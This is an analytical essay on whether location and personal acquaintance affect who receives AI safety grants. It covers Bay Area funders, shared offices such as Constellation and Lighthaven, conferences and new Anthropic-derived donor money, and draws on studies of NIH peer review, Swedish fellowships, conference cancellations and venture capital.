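Coefficient Giving's database has bigger gaps. According to the bulletin, Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025 and 75 grants worth $240.6 million for 2026 so far. The database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together these come to about as much as everything the fund has listed for 2026. Redwood accounted for much of the Bay Area's share in 2021 and 2022 and is now in line for more than three times as much as it received then, but a count made from the database would leave out the new money.

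In November 2025, an earlier page of the same database listed 25 AI grants from Open Philanthropy, including governance work, which totalled about $27.9 million. Three of them, worth $0.9 million or 3%, went to recipients with Berkeley in their name. Recipients named after Oxford, Massachusetts, Illinois or Texas got $10.5 million, or 38%. The other 59% went to organisations whose names don't indicate a location. This is very different from the 66% of 2021 and 2022, but it isn't good evidence of a trend, because none of these grants came close to the size of Redwood's.

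New funders are adding to the gap. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in 2026, but the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

### A count of one round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is complete enough to try a count by hand. It has 88 recommendations but no location column, so the table below gives a location only for organisations whose main base is well known and leaves the rest unassigned.

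| Main base | Organisations | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | AI Futures Project, MIRI, Lightcone Infrastructure, Palisade Research, FAR AI, METR, Center for Humane Technology, Center for AI Safety, MATS Research, Topos Institute, Foresight Institute, and a Berkeley university centre on cybersecurity | 12 | $9.1 million |
| Elsewhere | SecureDNA, RAND, GovAI, SecureBio, Oxford China Policy Lab, ACS Research, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Simon Institute, ILINA, Singapore AI Safety Hub, SaferAI, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OAISIS, Center on Long-Term Risk, Cornell, Forethought, Legal Safety Lab, Toronto, FABRIC, ALTER | 20 | $8.8 million |
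| Unassigned | Everyone else, including remote teams, individuals and groups split between cities | 56 | $16.4 million |

The Bay Area's share is therefore at least 27% of the money. It could be as high as 74% if every unassigned recipient were there, which is very unlikely. The Bay Area's minimum share of the number of grants is lower, at 14%, because its groups received larger sums, $761,000 on average compared with $442,000 for the groups placed elsewhere. Five of the nine recommendations above $900,000 went to groups in Berkeley, which received $7.0 million of the $12.2 million recommended in those nine.

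Sorting the grants by the receiving charity's address would put about $1.1 million of work in Kenya and England into Berkeley, because money for ILINA and the Oxford China Policy Lab goes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The list also shows recommended grants, which are not always paid. About half of the Bay Area sum, $4.5 million, was a promise to match outside donations, so those groups had to raise money from others first.

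The 2026 round was much larger. According to the bulletin, it had $63.13 million in recommendations across 115 grants, and Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor, supplying $29.03 million of the total. The Freedom Track again far exceeded its forecast, at $31.22 million. The 2025 figure is a poor guide to the Bay Area's share in 2026, because a few recommenders with unusual tastes could have changed that share in either direction.

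### The missing denominator

Suppose we had a complete and accurate list of grants, and 60 of every 100 went to the Bay Area. We still couldn't say whether living there helps applicants, because the list would leave out everyone who was turned down. The made-up cases below all produce the same list. In each, the funder backs only strong applicants but can't afford to fund all of them.

| What is going on | All applicants: Bay Area / elsewhere | Strong applicants: Bay Area / elsewhere | Grants: Bay Area / elsewhere | Strong applicants who win: Bay Area / elsewhere |
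|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder favours people nearby | 200 / 200 | 75 / 75 | 60 / 40 | 80% / 53% |
| Bay Area proposals are better | 200 / 200 | 90 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 67% / 67% |
| More researchers have moved to the Bay Area | 300 / 200 | 90 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 67% / 67% |

The public sees only the column of grants, which is the same in every row. If the funder also published the number of applicants from each place, we could identify the last case, where 20% of applicants succeed wherever they live. But we still couldn't separate favouritism from better proposals, because in both cases 30% of Bay Area applicants succeed and 20% of the others do. To separate them, we would need a measure of quality that does not come from the funder. Even then, a gap like the one in the top row need not mean favouritism, since a funder that knows more about local applicants will also produce one.

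The Community Building Grants are the only case in this network where a funder gave acceptance rates by place. Those rates, which came in the Centre's reply, made Europe's 89.5% look less like a preference for Europeans and more like a difference in who applied, though the Centre gave no figures on the quality of the applications.

Some funders publish overall success rates. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants and accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected at a first look. Neither rate is broken down by where applicants lived. The list of grantees was also incomplete, because 52 of them, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. A $1 million round on the site grantmaking.ai in 2026 drew 581 applications and funded 33. Its reviewers endorsed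 91, according to Manifund, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. If the organisers released the locations of the 91 and the 33, readers could check whether distance made endorsed projects less likely to be funded.

The problem is worse for other funders. Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, so for much of its money there are no rejected applicants to examine. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a count of the people the recommenders turned down would still leave out those no Speculator had backed. In both cases, the people most likely to have missed out because of distance are the hardest to find.

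In the 2019 discussion, one commenter, who could not move to a hub for family reasons, argued that the most dedicated and capable people gravitate to the hubs and that grants follow them there. The analyst wondered whether the hubs would attract so many people if there were more money elsewhere. The funders' location may matter little if researchers move to Berkeley to be near other researchers. But if they move because they expect to find money there, location affects who gets funded even when grantmakers treat every application fairly, and this puts people who can't move at a disadvantage.

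## Shared offices, events and new donors in Berkeley and San Francisco

A researcher who moves to Berkeley still has to get into the places where grantmakers spend their time. Anyone can apply to some of these places, and at others the staff choose whom to invite. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has paid for much of the best-known one.

### Constellation

Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley with a shared office for people from AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments. According to *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation*, more than 100 people a week worked there in 2025, and hundreds more came for shorter visits. Constellation's *Expression of Interest*, a job notice, gives a weekly figure of more than 200.

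Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended $3 million for Constellation's office in June 2023, when people from about 20 organisations used it. Open Philanthropy noted on the grant page, *Constellation — Coworking Space*, that some of its own staff also worked there, but not how many or in what jobs. Two other grants, *Constellation — General Support* ($3.2 million) and *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses* ($16.75 million), bring the total to at least $22.95 million. Longview had someone in the office in late 2025, and Constellation's interim chief executive used to work at Coefficient, according to Constellation's staff list.

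Outsiders can join Constellation through an open application to its Visiting Fellowship, and people can also refer others by email. The fellowship takes people who already work full time on AI safety. It lasts three to six months, with a new group each quarter. Constellation pays for travel, housing and meals and helps with visas, but it pays no stipend. It does not allow remote participation and expects fellows in the office at least three days a week on average. One stated purpose is to strengthen fellows' networks.

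The programme does bring in people from elsewhere. Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, an earlier page about the programme, lists among the 2024 fellows a research scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctoral student from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Both already belonged to well-known institutions, though Constellation presumably chose its more impressive fellows for display. The fellowship removes most of the expense of distance but still takes time, so someone with small children in Nairobi, or a job that does not allow six months' leave, cannot use it.

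To stay longer, a person needs Constellation's approval, even if they live nearby. Constellation offers "ongoing access for select individuals and teams", and its job notice for a *Program Coordinator (UX)* lists membership review among the duties.

### Why Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, kept a similar office in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023. Around 100 people had more or less permanent access, and 500 to 600 used it at some point. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces the messages in which Habryka and a colleague, Ben, explained to members the decision to close.

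Ben said the Lightcone team invited people whose work it respected and kept out people who had broken important norms or whom many others would find repellent. It also invited people and organisations in good standing in effective altruism, and major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX counted as a sign of good standing. Ben said this last test had dominated many of the choices over the previous year.

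So a grant could help someone get a place at this office. Lightcone had plenty of grantees, but some were there because they had already won money, so their number alone is not enough to show that working there helped people win it. The same caution applies to any office that admits people on their reputation.

The main reasons for closing were that Habryka had lost much of his trust in effective altruism and the groups around it after FTX collapsed, and that he feared a good deal of AI safety work was speeding up AI development. These reasons had little to do with who got grants, but some of the complaints did concern money. Ben thought that many newcomers had come for interesting, well-paid work, or because they noticed "a lot of resources being handed out in a very high-trust way". One person at the office often could not tell whether newcomers were curious about some research or working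 out how the rewards were distributed, because the questions were so similar.

Habryka thought that Lightcone, Constellation and the extra money had made the Bay Area's inner circles much worse. Although he was well connected, he worried about missing important gatherings. He had also given in to social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, and thought this was probably "a terrible mistake". If he was right, social ease partly determined who got into the office, and therefore who got any advantage that members had with funders.

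The account is more credible because people rarely criticise their own projects so harshly. But it dates from a low point, and Habryka suspected that part of his unhappiness came from feeling alienated as the scene became more professional.

Two of the observations suggest that sharing an office doesn't help newcomers much. Ben saw few new projects come out of the space, except among people who already had a long history together. Many researchers had told Habryka that they thought better after leaving Berkeley or keeping their distance from its social core, though he did not know whether their work supported this.

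### Lighthaven

Lightcone's present venue, Lighthaven, is a campus in Berkeley that opened in 2023. It has hosted the research training programme MATS and conferences such as Manifest and LessOnline, according to LessWrong's *Lighthaven*. In the year before Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, about $500,000 of Lightcone's donations supported the campus, which ran more than 35 programmes and large events. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)*, which reproduces Coefficient's grants list, includes grants to Lightcone of $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023. Good Ventures later stopped funding the rationality community.

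A reader later asked why Lightcone had opened Lighthaven after deciding that its offices might be harmful. The team replied in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that only 10 to 20 people, including its own staff, are permanently based at Lighthaven, and that Lightcone mostly charges for what it provides. The team thought charging made people's behaviour "a lot less weird and sycophantic".

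Outsiders can often get into Lighthaven by buying a ticket or joining a programme. Few people are there every day, but those who are share a campus with the organisation that runs Lightcone Commons, the platform where donors follow paid evaluators.

### The in-person rule at the Foresight Institute

San Francisco has shared workspaces too, such as Manifund's Mox and the Foresight Institute's hub, which has a counterpart in Berlin. Foresight is unusual in including physical presence in its grant criteria. Applicants to its 2026 call could ask for money, office space or computing power separately, but Foresight "strongly" prioritises people who want to contribute in person and considers requests for money alone "only in exceptional cases". Grants are typically between $30,000 and $100,000.

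Foresight has this rule because it values the hubs for the collaboration that happens between scheduled events. The rule differs from favouring acquaintances because it concerns what grantees will do after the decision, so an applicant may be a complete stranger to the staff. A team can also qualify without moving, by spending dedicated periods at a hub, and the trip from Warsaw to Berlin is fairly short.

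Still, the rule excludes some people who would be eligible under an ordinary open call. A good researcher in Lagos who cannot get a visa for Germany or the US would have to qualify as an exceptional case. Applicants can let Foresight pass their proposals to Lightcone Commons, which gives them a chance of funding from other donors.

### Conferences and closed gatherings

The conferences are easier to get into than the offices. EA Global, the main conference series of effective altruism, met at a San Francisco hotel from 13 to 15 February 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism says in *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* that it chooses the attendees. One of its organisers wrote in *David Solar's quick takes* that the bar is lower than people often assume. EA Cambridge, a student group in England, told its members in *EA Cam goes to San Fran* that the conference accepts 86% of applicants.

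Accepted applicants may also have to pay for travel. EA Cambridge estimated flights at about £600 and advised members to ask their university for help. Some attendees can get travel support or a free ticket, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global*. Applications closed on 1 February and answers were due by 4 February, nine days before the event. Someone in San Francisco could decide to go at the last minute, but an applicant who needed a visa had to start much earlier.

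EA Global does not favour the Bay Area overall. It also holds conferences in London and on the US East Coast, and the 2025 London conference was its largest up to then, according to *EA Global 2026*.

EAGxBerkeley, a smaller conference held at Lighthaven in August 2026 for around 500 people, does favour locals. According to *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, the organisers gave priority to applicants with a stake in the region and could reimburse travel for only some of the others. This is normal for a regional event, and volunteers organise similar conferences elsewhere, but few regions have as many grantmakers within a short train ride. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers looking for leads at conferences, so some probably attend EAGxBerkeley, though the organisers' announcements do not include a figure.

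Outsiders know least about invitation-only gatherings. Freeman, who organised the event Future Forum, once listed Bay Area gatherings for a reader, including retreats whose organisers invite people or select them from applicants. Freeman would not have been surprised if there were twice as many as on the list.

Manifund co-founder Austin Chen wrote a set of questions for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people with relevant knowledge. He published the questions on 26 November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), so people at the summit could discuss them about six weeks before everyone else saw them. Nothing suggests that anyone won a grant there. Any advantage would be more indirect, since people who know what funders are worried about can propose projects that address those worries.

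### Evidence that attendance leads to grants

There is little direct evidence linking getting into a place with getting money. The clearest comes from Constellation's Astra programme in 2023. Constellation says it recommended its invitees to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, which decided to give each accepted applicant $15,000 for ten weeks of independent research.

People got into Astra by applying, and admission led more or less automatically to a grant that paid for their time on the programme, much like a stipend. This shows that a funder on another continent was willing to rely on Constellation's selection, but not that meeting a grantmaker over lunch improves anyone's chances. Applicants who could not spend ten weeks in Berkeley missed out on both the place and the grant.

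Constellation now tells applicants who cannot afford to come that it may arrange a paid residency or help them find funding. It does not say how often it has done this or which funders it approaches.

People who go to conferences seem to think they can find money there. Before an EA Global conference, a group in San Francisco's Mission District held a preparation evening, *Let's optimize our EAG experience together*, partly for people "looking for a job or funding". They could practise a 30-second pitch and get feedback from experienced attendees. The listing showed 36 people going. The evening also suggests a small local advantage, since visitors who arrived the night before the conference would have missed the coaching.

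Grantmakers occasionally mention conversations in their write-ups, as Alex Zhu did for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, but he did not say where he had met the applicants.

None of this evidence compares people who attended with similar people who did not. People who go to EA Global are probably more committed and better informed than those who stay at home, and would win more grants even if they never met a funder. The Centre for Effective Altruism must already have records of the accepted applicants who asked for travel money, not all of whom receive it. It could compare the grants won over two years by those who received the money and those who did not. The comparison would be cleanest if the Centre chose among borderline requests by lottery, because otherwise it would tend to fund the most promising people.

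### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KQED. The company will also put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

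Employees are a third source. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own. The match was three to one for early hires, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), and about half of all employees take part in matching. Under a three-to-one match, an employee's gift of $1 million in shares to a friend's research group brings the group $4 million. Most of this money has not yet been given, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

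Estimates of future giving are large and cover all causes, not only AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) describes this as a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated at least $37 billion.

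How much of this has reached AI safety is unknown. The company and its founders have not broken down their pledges by cause, and several of the purposes they have named are not AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and it said the new fund might also be used for this. It says that much of its safety research will continue inside the company. At least one co-founder plans to give to a US government programme of savings accounts for children, according to the Treasury Secretary.

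Anthropic put $50 million into an account at the San Francisco Foundation, which shares its initials with the Survival and Flourishing Fund but is unrelated to it. The money must go to Bay Area community organisations by the end of 2027, and the first recipients include a food bank and a winter shelter. The foundation's chief executive praised Anthropic for its commitment to "the place it calls home" (San Francisco Foundation, 2026). This is ordinary local giving, so it is little evidence of how Anthropic would choose between AI safety researchers.

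If 1% of the founders' pledge and the company fund went to AI safety, it would come to about $1.9 billion, nearly twice what Hazell expected all the field's grantmakers to direct in 2026, though the money would arrive over many years.

The new donors will not suit every applicant, for reasons unrelated to where the applicant lives. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which rules out some of the work that the Center for AI Policy did in Washington. People who got rich from an AI company may be reluctant to support someone like Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, who wants AI development to stop.

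### How employees choose recipients

Reports cover how Anthropic's employees can give in far more detail than how they pick recipients. The company works with Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. These accounts make giving easy, but they also make it hard to study how donors choose recipients, because the charity's public records generally list grants without linking them to individual donors.

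A new donor can back people they know, look at what colleagues support, hire an adviser such as Longview, or follow evaluators on Lightcone Commons. Backing people they know is the quickest option for a busy engineer. Transformer's impression is that almost any AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends or partners at a leading AI company or in their own office, which suggests that many of these donors will have a friend who needs money.

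The best public example of recipients and employees meeting comes from outside AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press, in the article KQED republished, that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees. He expects quite a bit of new support for animal advocacy, with midsize donors playing an outsize role. He also says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

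Berger, of Coefficient, expects something similar. He said Coefficient might grow a lot, but he does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Coefficient has an interest in playing down its power, but the size of the founders' pledge makes his forecast believable.

Others doubt that the donors will be very varied. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), by the journalist Alex Shultz, describes the newly rich staff as effective altruists, open or hidden, or at least people curious about the movement. Shultz objects to the movement's ideas, but if he is right about the staff, the new money would come from people who read the same forums and go to the same conferences as the existing grantmakers.

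### Whether more donors would help strangers

Having many donors could make an applicant less dependent on any one circle of friends, but the donors could also all belong to the same circle. As a made-up example, suppose each donor knows 10% of the good applicants in Berkeley and 1% of those in Nairobi, and the donors have completely separate social circles. The table gives the chance that at least one donor knows a particular applicant.

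| Number of separate donors | Applicant in Berkeley | Applicant in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99% |

With five donors, the Berkeley applicant is about eight times as likely to be known to one of them. With 500, the difference almost disappears, although each donor still knows ten times as many people in Berkeley. But if the 500 donors fall into five groups of friends, and everyone in a group knows the same applicants, the chances are the same as for five donors (the first row), because the extra 495 donors add money but no new contacts.

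Real donors are somewhere in between. More than 2,500 Anthropic employees, nearly half the staff, work at its San Francisco headquarters, so many potential donors share one workplace. The rest work elsewhere, and some of them presumably know researchers whom nobody in Berkeley has met. Employees also know friends and teachers from the many universities and countries they came from. A donor who grew up in Bangalore might fund a former professor there without asking any grantmaker.

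The shortage of people to vet grants makes donors more likely to rely on friends. Hazell estimates that there are a few dozen full-time grantmakers. If another $1 billion a year arrived and their number stayed the same, each would be responsible for about twice as much money. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Donors who cannot find an experienced adviser would have to assess strangers themselves or give to people they already trust.

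Lightcone Commons could either strengthen or weaken the effect of acquaintance on grants. It says donors see all the applications, and almost all the evaluations, before they commit any money. The platform also takes in applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Grantmaking.ai, so a stranger who has applied to one of them might reach many donors at once. Donors can also bring in evaluators from their own networks, which should widen the range of applicants whom someone on the platform knows.

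However, evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors allocate to them, which rewards those with the biggest following. If most of the new donors defer to the same few well-known people in Berkeley, the platform will let those people's personal connections influence far more money. Lightcone could show whether this is happening by publishing how many donors follow each evaluator and how many grantees each evaluator already knew.

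The new money will probably increase the influence of local acquaintance at first. Shares become available in spring 2027, which leaves donors little time to train grantmakers, but they can fund a friend's project at once. The effect could fade if donors appoint evaluators in other countries or if enough donors read open applications. Both expectations are untested because donors have made so few of the gifts.

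The donors also share a financial risk unrelated to whom they know. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, an applicant with grants from Tallinn, Moskovitz and three Anthropic employees could have all five seemingly independent funders hit by one crash in the same month.

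A crash would probably be hardest on people without connections. The organiser of Condor Camp in Brazil believed that experimental projects, many of them in poorer countries, had suffered most from the collapse of FTX. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, suggesting that funding would matter much less if AI had stalled. That may be true for the field as a whole, but a researcher in São Paulo whose only grant had come from an engineer's shares would still be without a salary.

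## Studies of acquaintance and distance in science and venture funding

Nobody seems to have compared people who met AI safety grantmakers with similar people who never did. Researchers have made such comparisons in other fields, including government grants for medical research, academic conferences and venture capital. These studies are better evidence than testimony because the researchers either had records of rejected applicants or could use an outside event that changed who met whom. But they describe other people in other systems, so how much each result applies to AI safety grants is a matter of judgement.

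### Telling better information from favouritism

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses panels of working scientists to judge proposals. A panel member may understand an applicant's field unusually well, and may also want that field to get money. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) measures both effects using 93,558 applications from 36,785 researchers between 1992 and 2005. All were for the R01, the standard NIH grant for a university laboratory, worth $1.7 million on average.

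Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. These ties were intellectual, and many of the applicants and reviewers they linked may never have met. NIH rules bar an applicant's co-authors, colleagues and former advisers from discussing or voting on the application, so the results do not cover close personal ties.

Good scientists get cited more, so an applicant with many related reviewers may simply be a better scientist. Li controlled for this by using the difference between permanent and temporary members of NIH panels. Permanent members serve for four years and typically write the first assessments of eight to ten applications per meeting. Temporary members write one or two, so they have less influence. The two groups are similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Suppose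 two reviewers have cited Anna and two have cited Ben, but both of Anna's are permanent members and only one of Ben's is. Their reputations are about equal, so if applicants like Anna win more often, it is probably because their reviewers had more influence.

Applications won a grant 21.4% of the time. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3% of that rate. Before Li corrected for applicants' records and for the total number of reviewers who had cited them, the estimate was 3.3 points, so nearly four fifths of the apparent benefit came from something else, mostly the applicants' own achievements. A simple count of how often well-connected people win AI safety grants could overstate the benefit of connections by as much.

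To tell how much of the remaining advantage came from information and how much from bias, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. R01 applicants have often nearly finished the first part of the research when they apply, so they tend to publish it whether or not they get the money. Li matched words in each proposal's title with papers the applicant published within a year of the panel meeting, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers later received. This gave Li a measure of quality for both rejected and funded applications, which no public list of AI safety grants can provide.

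If reviewers know more about work related to their own, strong related applicants should gain and weak ones should lose, whereas favouritism towards their own field should help both equally. Li found evidence of both effects. Bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points for each additional permanent panel member who had cited them, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation's improvement in quality. But panels also responded over 50% more strongly to quality when a permanent member had cited the applicant.

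Li also compared the same researcher's applications at different meetings, where different numbers of reviewers had cited that researcher. In this test, a good proposal did little better than a weak one unless at least one reviewer had cited the applicant. Habryka described a similar problem in 2019, when he could not tell which strangers had good plans.

Li then estimated what would have happened if panels had treated related applicants as strangers. About 2,500 of the decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have drawn 2–3% fewer citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Treating related applicants as strangers removes the reviewers' knowledge along with their bias. A funder that could remove only the bias would do better than one that removed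 both or neither, but Li told the American Economic Association, for *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that this is much harder than excluding people.

Li's figure for bias may be too low. As Li acknowledges, established researchers get some citations because they are established, so a panel that favours them will appear to have spotted quality.

By contrast, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, cite a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to a proposal judged it more harshly, perhaps because experts see more flaws. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues also argue that scores depend systematically on the distance between a proposal and an evaluator's knowledge. This may be compatible with Li's result, because NIH reviewers knew whose proposal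 they were reading and some of their favour may have been for the person rather than the topic. The settings differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess, but it matters for AI safety, where grantmakers nearly always know the applicant's name.

The differences between panels were larger than the effect of ties. In a typical panel, raising a proposal's quality by one standard deviation raised its chance of a grant by 6.3%. In a panel better than three quarters of the others, the increase was 13.3%. In the worst quarter to third of panels, better proposals were less likely to win. Ignoring related reviewers would have lowered the increase in a typical panel only to 4.7%. An applicant might therefore gain more from a capable panel than from a familiar one. This is relevant to funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where the evaluators change every round.

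Li's estimates leave out people who never applied. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, an article for a business school magazine, Li asks why a researcher who expects bias against her field or institution would put effort into a good application. Li gave the American Economic Association the similar example of a student at a rural institution who looks at a clubby field and decides not to enter it. The commenter who expected trouble getting money for an unconnected professor had a similar worry about effective altruism.

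The finding that knowing an applicant's work helps a funder choose well is probably the one that applies best to AI safety grants. The size of the bias probably doesn't carry over, because the review processes differ. About 30 reviewers attended each NIH meeting, and up to three of them assessed an application before the others discussed it. At the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, one manager usually judged an application and a second person checked the decision. The NIH also keeps an applicant's closest contacts out of the room, while AI safety funders have often let them stay.

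### Whether recusal removes the advantage

Two Swedish scientists found evidence that an applicant can benefit from a friend on the committee even when the friend does not vote. In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council received 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Reviewers scored the applicant's competence and the proposal's relevance and methods, each from 0 to 4. The council refused to release the scores until a court ruled that they were public documents.

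In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) compared the competence scores with the applicants' publications, mainly to test whether reviewers marked women down, and concluded that they did. The council's records also noted when an applicant had a tie to a committee member, who then could not score that person, so Wennerås and Wold could see how the remaining reviewers treated a colleague's associate.

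The study measured publications in impact points. A paper in a journal whose articles receive three citations a year on average is worth three points. Among applicants of the same sex with the same number of points, those with a tie scored 0.22 higher for competence. To make up for having no tie, an applicant needed 67 more points, roughly the value of three papers in *Nature*. The average applicant had 40 points.

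Wennerås and Wold concluded that the neutral reviewers had compensated for their colleague's absence by giving higher scores. Applicants with ties had better records on average, but those records did not account for the extra 0.22.

The study was small, though. About one applicant in eight had a tie, or roughly 14 people, and the margin of error on the 67 points runs from 29 to 105. Impact points are also a crude measure of ability. Reviewers may have known good things about these applicants that didn't show in their publications, such as the standard of training in a colleague's laboratory. Unlike Li's method, the Swedish one can't separate such knowledge from loyalty.

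Few others have repeated the work. Sandström (2011) calls for more research, explaining that studies of conflicts of interest are rare because data are lacking. The paper lists only a few that have shown the influence of a "friend" on the committee. One of them, Sandström and Hällsten (2008), used the same definition of a tie, based on what committee members themselves reported.

Habryka had the opposite experience on the Long-Term Future Fund, where recusal made a grant much less likely. Both accounts may be right. The Swedish reviewers were scientists judging applications in their committee's field, so they could form a view without their recused colleague, and politeness could make that view more favourable. Habryka's colleagues often couldn't judge a project without the one person who understood it. If so, recusal hurts applicants most at funders with the fewest informed staff, and does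 least to remove favouritism where several qualified staff know one another well.

The fund could test this with its own spreadsheet of scores, because managers with a conflict abstained, much as the Swedish reviewers did. Someone with access could check whether the remaining managers scored applicants higher or lower when a colleague had abstained, after controlling for the applicants' earlier work. The fund would not have to publish any names.

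### What people lose when a meeting does not happen

Hurricane Isaac led the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting. People who choose to attend a conference usually differ from those who stay home, but the cancellation kept everyone away regardless of talent or ambition. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses the cancellation to estimate how the meeting would have affected the people who would have attended.

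The study covered 17,467 academics and used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups. Suppose that joint papers among people due to attend the cancelled meeting fell from 100 to 90, while those among a similar group whose meeting went ahead rose from 100 to 105. The first group's total would probably also have risen to 105 without the cancellation, so the cancellation reduced it by 15 papers. In the real data, the cancellation made academics 16% less likely to write an article with someone else who was due to attend.

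Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, which covered an earlier version of the research, reported that the people due to attend later wrote 548 papers together, when 624 would have been expected. The loss was greatest among academics who worked far apart and on closely related topics. The published article also found that conferences make co-authorship less clustered, and that collaborations formed at them lead to more successful papers, especially when the co-authors are new to each other or work in different places.

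Meeting in person therefore mattered most for people who would not otherwise have met. If the same is true in AI safety, conferences could help distant applicants more than local ones. Two Berkeley researchers who miss each other at EA Global may meet at a party a week later, but a researcher in Nairobi may have no other chance to meet either that year. A permanent shared office probably helps local applicants more, since it offers frequent meetings to people who already live nearby. Travel grants for conferences may offset distance more cheaply than they appear to, provided that grantmakers attend and talk to newcomers.

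The same cancellation also affected whether people noticed new work. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin studied 29,142 articles and found that presenting one at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Active grantmakers can only approach people they think of, so a talk they hear may help a researcher more than an equally good paper they never open.

Still, neither study measured grants. Two academics who start a paper together share the work and the credit, and can easily drop it if it goes badly. A grantmaker risks a donor's money and must also judge whether the person is honest, which a good conversation may not reveal. The academics also already belonged to a profession and had an established meeting to attend. The 16% is therefore good evidence that short meetings create working relationships that would not otherwise exist, but it does not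 measure how many of those relationships would lead to money.

### Distance between investors and companies

Venture capital is closer to grantmaking in one way, because investors choose among unproven people with plans. It is also concentrated in the Bay Area. Lerner (2010) reported that more than half of the 1,000 venture capital offices listed in a standard directory were in San Francisco, Boston or New York, as were more than 49% of the US companies that venture investors had financed.

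*Buy local?* (Chen, Gompers and colleagues, 2010) found that venture firms based in the three cities did better than firms elsewhere, whatever stage they invested at. But the advantage came from unusually good results on investments in places where they had no office.

Chen and colleagues found that distant investments did better than local ones, which is surprising if nearness mainly gives investors better information. In the invented example of a fair funder that knows more about its acquaintances, the acquaintances it funds turn out better on average than the strangers. A likely reason for the finding is that firms demand more of a distant company before they invest, so they fund only very promising ones. Local investors may also invite well-known firms from the big cities into their best deals.

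If firms do set a higher bar for distant companies, some of those companies go unfunded even though they are better than funded companies near an investor's office. The firms need not be prejudiced, since an investor who joins a company's board and visits every month spends more time travelling to a distant one and can reasonably want a higher return. The study's design cannot show which explanation is right, because nothing outside the firms' control determined where they invested.

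AI safety funders could make the same comparison with their own grants. If projects far from the grantmakers have turned out better on average than projects nearby, the funders have probably been too strict with distant applicants, too generous with local ones, or both. Better average results nearby would be harder to interpret, because good information or real differences between applicants could also produce them.

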